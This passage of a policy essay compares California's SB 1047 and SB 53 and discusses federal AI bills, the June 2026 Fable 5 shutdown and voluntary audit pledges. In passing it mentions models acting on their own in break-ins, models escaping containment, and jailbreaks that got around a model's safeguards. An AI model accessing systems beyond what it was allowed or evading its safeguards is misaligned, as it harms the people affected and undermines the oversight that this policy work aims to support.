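| Safety plan | Before training, to a standard of reasonable care | Published framework, with the company's own standards | Weakened |
| Testing | Required before release, with repeatable records | Large developers publish summaries of their assessments | Weakened |
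| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Shutdown capability | For copies the developer controls | No | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Weakened |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
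| Updating the thresholds | By regulation | By recommendation to the legislature | Weakened |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, including contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Weakened |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Kept |

SB 53 also added the transparency report and the summaries of internal risks that large developers send the state. SB 1047 would have made developers publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, but would not have required an equivalent public report for each model.

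The change to incident reporting already matters. The July 2025 text of SB 53 counted a loss of control as an incident if it damaged "rights in money or property", not only if it hurt someone. That text might have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which the signed law probably does not cover. SB 1047 might have covered it too, because it counted a model acting on its own if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

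### Better aim or less force?

One interpretation is that criticism produced a better-targeted law, and the 2024 amendments support this. Opponents identified an exemption nobody could sensibly use, a threat of perjury over forecasts and an ambiguous shutdown rule, and legislators fixed all three. Legislators also exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public records requests, after Andreessen Horowitz complained that competitors could use such requests to obtain confidential information. SB 53's revenue test went further in protecting startups.

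But legislators had made most of these repairs before the veto, so the repairs don't explain what disappeared in 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. The clearest case is the audit, which the September amendments removed while confining the main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Concern for startups can justify the revenue test, but it can't also justify removing the audit, because companies that large can afford an auditor.

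Opponents could reply that auditors still had no agreed standards in 2025. That was a good reason to delay the audits, which legislators had already done by more than four years, but a weaker reason to drop them. The release ban is harder to judge. A vague word such as "unreasonable" could lead a cautious company to withhold a useful model, but without some such limit a company can describe a serious risk accurately and release the model anyway.

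New York went through a similar process. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The amended act is close to SB 53, and its penalties are a tenth as large. Because both states removed the same provisions, they were probably not just correcting drafting errors.

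Wiener's compromise may still have been sensible. The California Senate passed its first version of SB 1047 by 32 to 1, but the governor vetoed the bill, so it achieved nothing directly. SB 53 became law and gave other states a model to build on. Illinois has since added the audit requirement that California removed. Nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 if it had required audits from 2030.

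Bills before Congress in late 2026 would bring back much of what California dropped. The FRONTIER Act includes yearly audits, and its July text adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a power to halt a dangerous model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a shutdown capability. MONITOR and SAFE would go further than SB 1047's ban on risky releases, because government officials could block a model before its release. Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state could have challenged that judgment in court.

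Criminal penalties have also returned, in a form that avoids the main objection from 2024. Under FRONTIER's July text, an executive could be prosecuted for wilfully defying an order to stop. The executive would know what the order required and would not have to swear to a forecast of what a model might do.

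## How expected rules change the plans of startups, investors and open developers

Developers have to decide whom to hire, what to build and when to release it before they know which of the bills before Congress will pass, or in what form. So a bill can change what they do before it becomes law, and even if it never does.

### When it pays to prepare

Suppose a startup that trains its own models hears that a safety law may pass next year. It could spend $300,000 now on a safety plan and proper test records. If it waits and the law passes, it will have to rush the work, hire outside lawyers and delay its product, at a total cost of $1.2 million. If the law doesn't pass, the startup will have wasted any money it spent preparing.

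Preparing pays if

p × f × $1.2 million > $300,000

where *p* is the chance that the law passes and *f* is the share of the late cost that the preparation would save. If the preparation fits the final text perfectly, *f* is 1 and the chance has to exceed 25%. If only half of it would fit, the chance has to exceed 50%. If only a quarter would fit, the startup merely breaks even when the law is certain to pass.

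Companies therefore prepare less well when their expectations are vague, even if everyone agrees that some law is coming. A founder who hears that Congress will "do something about AI" learns about *p* but nothing about *f*. The details can also change quickly. A company that read the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 and planned for a single national rule would have had to redo its plans in November, when the sponsor decided to leave stronger state laws in place.

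The example leaves out any other benefit of preparing. If the safety plan would be worth $100,000 to the startup anyway, because it wins a customer or prevents an accident, the chance only has to exceed about 17%.

### Four responses

OpenAI prepared early for federal review of its GPT-5.6 models. It was working with the Trump administration on their release before the government had forced any company to withdraw a model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

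Meta appears to have tried to avoid the EU's duties for general-purpose models by restricting who could use Llama 4. The licence for the models, released in April 2025, barred people and companies based in the European Union from using them, four months before the duties began to apply. The licence gave no reason, but Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation for a similar exclusion in 2024. Developers can also stay outside a rule by training just below a compute threshold.

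Some companies temporarily withhold a product. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although no statute required it. Others try to change the rules, as Anthropic did with a draft bill and several investors did with campaign money.

Small developers have fewer of these options. A volunteer project doesn't have $300,000 to spend on preparing, so a threatening bill may persuade it to stop. An open developer that expects a licensing law also has a reason to publish its weights sooner, before anyone can refuse permission. Legislators strengthen this incentive if they are more lenient with models already released, as the EU was when it gave models on the market by 2 August 2025 two more years to comply. OpenAI published its gpt-oss weights three days after that date, so evidently not every developer rushed to qualify for the extra time.

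### The order of 2 June 2026

In the Claude Fable 5 episode, a company had to plan around a rule whose content it couldn't find out. On 21 May, President Trump had declined to sign an earlier version of an order on frontier models. PBS quotes him as saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create two things:

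- A classified process for measuring how well models can hack, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a "covered frontier model".
- A voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The order also stated that this part did not authorise mandatory licensing for developing, publishing or releasing new models. That should have reassured open developers in particular, because a government can't easily stop an open release without the power to require a licence for publication.

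On 9 June, a week into the 60 days, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. The company knew the government was worried about hacking, but the threshold and the framework did not exist yet.

### The shutdown and the restoration

Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the two sides disagree about how serious this was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem, in which Fable 5 identified software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic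 found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order was made under export control laws, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

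Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call also gave no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Other sources said the government had warned the company that this release would be the first test case for the order.

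An outsider can't tell who was right, because there was no published standard to compare the model with. A published threshold would have settled whether Fable 5 exceeded it, but might not have settled whether Anthropic responded quickly enough, which seems to have annoyed officials just as much.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests, so users got a slightly worse product. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

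Anthropic had good reason to be accommodating, because the risk of another shutdown could have interfered with its plan to go public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### What the customers learned

The suspension disrupted the work of customers who had broken no rule. According to Axios' *Scoop*, developers' automated work froze mid-task, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. More than 100 technology and security executives wrote to the administration that weekend. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders" and created uncertainty in the market.

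Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every internal tool that could call the two models and to check whether foreign staff could reach the models indirectly. A bank has staff who can do this, but a seven-person startup might have to take an engineer off its product, and that engineer might be a foreign national whose own access needs checking.

A startup can prepare for this kind of event without guessing what a law will require. Suppose it would lose $20,000 a day if its main model disappeared. A 19-day interruption, the time from 12 June to 1 July, would cost it $380,000. If keeping a second supplier's model tested and ready costs $60,000 a year, the expense is worthwhile when the yearly chance of such an interruption is above about 16%. Vagueness about future rules encourages companies to keep their options open instead of preparing for a particular rule.

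An open-weight model is one of those options, because the developer can't switch off a copy on the customer's own hardware, even if ordered to. So if the government abruptly uses its power over hosted models, it may push some customers towards models it has less power over. The move to Chinese models in June is consistent with this, although Axios doesn't report how many companies switched or whether they switched back.

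Even a predictable review would affect customers. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30-day window could delay access to new capabilities. But a startup can plan around a 30-day delay that it knows about in advance.

### Why two rivals asked for a codified process

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, it asked for rules that applied equally to all frontier developers.

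OpenAI wanted something similar, though it had avoided a shutdown. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* explained that the company was limiting the release at the government's request, but objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process" for future releases.

These requests suited both companies, since a firm with a large Washington office can cope with a formal review. But the alternative would be even harder on other companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that companies would compete for political favours instead of trying to please customers. A startup founder can't expect Commerce Secretary Lutnick to take a call about a launch, as he did with OpenAI's Sam Altman that month.

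Discretion does have the advantage of speed. If Fable 5 had really given criminals the abilities of Mythos 5, few people would have wanted the government to wait out the 60 days. The July text of the FRONTIER Act keeps most of that speed by allowing a provisional order, and adds the reasons, deadline and hearing that Anthropic did not get.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by 1 August, but it did little to help anyone plan. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) later reported that it was still not public. A small developer can therefore do little more than guess *f* in the earlier formula.

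### How rules reach companies they don't cover

Most startups will never be subject to a frontier law, but they may still have to answer questions based on one. In *California's SB 53 and Emerging AI Regulation*, a guide for founders and investors, the law firm Mintz predicts that elements of SB 53 will appear in customers' purchasing checklists and in the due diligence investors do before buying a stake. Mintz also expects adversarial testing, protection of model weights and whistleblower policies to become normal even at companies below the law's thresholds.

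Contracts could turn those expectations into legal obligations. A hospital might ask a startup to warrant that it follows recognised AI safety practices. If the startup signs but follows none, it could owe the hospital damages for breach of contract, even if no safety statute covers companies of its size. The same promise to an investor could cause trouble when the founders try to sell the company.

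Mintz is making a prediction without counting actual contracts. As a law firm, it also has a financial interest in founders' worries. The prediction is still plausible because buyers like ready-made checklists. Whether a checklist improves safety depends on what is on it. For example, a startup that sells a legal research tool and has no model weights of its own gains nothing from writing a policy on protecting weights.

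Technical standards are another channel. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
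- how easily other people could find it

A shared scale would be useful, since the dispute in June was partly about severity. Anthropic has invited other developers to join, but large companies with hosted models are writing the first draft. The scale would work badly for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards by retraining them, without needing a clever prompt. Only the first two criteria would then be of much use to a regulator. If open developers want a standard that suits them, they should probably take part before insurers and auditors start relying on this one.

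### Auditors by 31 December

Auditors may soon become a stronger channel through which expected rules change plans. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as working with companies instead of regulating them. The accord contained four commitments but no dates.

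On 3 December the administration's Super Intelligence Force agreed dates with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
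| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are a response to that summer's break-ins. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's aim that models should not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

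The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with a lenient firm. Still, companies that follow the pledges are preparing for laws that may come. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationally. If a later law sets stricter rules on who may audit, companies will have to redo some of the work.

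This could affect startups in two ways, though it is too early for either to have happened. An auditor that checks how a frontier developer prevents misuse may ask about the businesses that use its models, and the developer may pass those questions on to them. The six companies could also hire most of the people qualified to do audits, which would make an audit more expensive for a smaller company whose customer asks for one.

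### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, outside evaluators would assess companies for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

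The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a safety advocacy group, noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

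If such a law had been in force during the Fable 5 episode in June, the government would have had to explain to a judge why it was dangerous for Fable 5 to find flaws that weaker models could also find, and it might well have lost. But the government would face the same slow procedure with a model that really was dangerous, and the judge would probably know less about the model than the company defending it.

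The draft would also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would prevent Commerce from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. The rules would be easy to plan for because only Congress could change them, but for the same reason they would be likely to go out of date. A better compromise would let officials revise the standards on a published timetable, so companies would know when a change might come.

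Hashim thought the draft better than FRONTIER on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said in response to the criticism that the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and would be revised.

### Campaign money

Companies and investors also spent money to influence who would write the rules. Much of it went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a count that puts this spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle.

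The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. The contest was partly between two groups of AI companies and their investors, and startups without rich backers had little direct part in it.

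The most expensive race was a Democratic congressional primary in which Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on it, about 42% of their primary spending. Stan gives a higher total of about $23 million, including more than $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum in a competitive race, backing a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who also lost.

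The money may still have had an effect that the election results don't show. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might hesitate to sponsor a similar bill. But the industry did not get a Congress that was clearly hostile to safety laws, so a company deciding whether to prepare should have raised its estimate of *p* after November. In the earlier example, a rise from 20% to 40% would change the startup's decision.

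### What would help small developers plan

A phase-in period between a law's final text and its first duties would let a startup see what the law requires before preparing. Suppose the startup in the first example has a year after the law passes and can then do the work for $300,000. If the law has a 40% chance of passing, the startup's expected cost is $120,000, compared with $300,000 for preparing now and $480,000 for doing everything late.

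The evidence for phase-ins is limited. Europe's privacy law gave companies two years to comply, yet near the end of that period many startups were still waiting for the large platforms' plans. A phase-in therefore seems to also need an early deadline for regulators and large suppliers to publish the details other companies are waiting for.

Templates should make it easier for startups to prepare for expected rules, and make their preparations more likely to meet those rules. If the regulator that will judge a safety plan also publishes a model plan for a small developer, a startup can copy the structure and spend its time on the contents. The EU's Code of Practice already includes a standard form for documenting a model. Nobody seems to have measured how much time the form saves, but templates take so little effort to produce that the missing evidence is a weak reason to wait. A safe harbour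 would give similar certainty, but would do more harm if the standard turned out to be wrong.

Shared testing addresses a cost that small developers can't meet alone. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, for automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost over $1 million. A public body could build such tests once and run them for many developers. The British and American institutes showed that this is feasible when they tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. But nobody has shown that shared testing lowers costs for startups or volunteers, or that the institutes could handle hundreds of models.

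Public computing has the least evidence so far. Mintz encourages startups to get involved in CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 provides for, and suggests it could reduce the advantages of the largest companies. But SB 53 only starts the planning, so the cluster can't yet help developers with duties that begin in January. Cheap computing would also do more to help a startup train a larger model than to help it understand a law. A template and a free test would probably be worth more to a small open developer, and a government could provide both much sooner.
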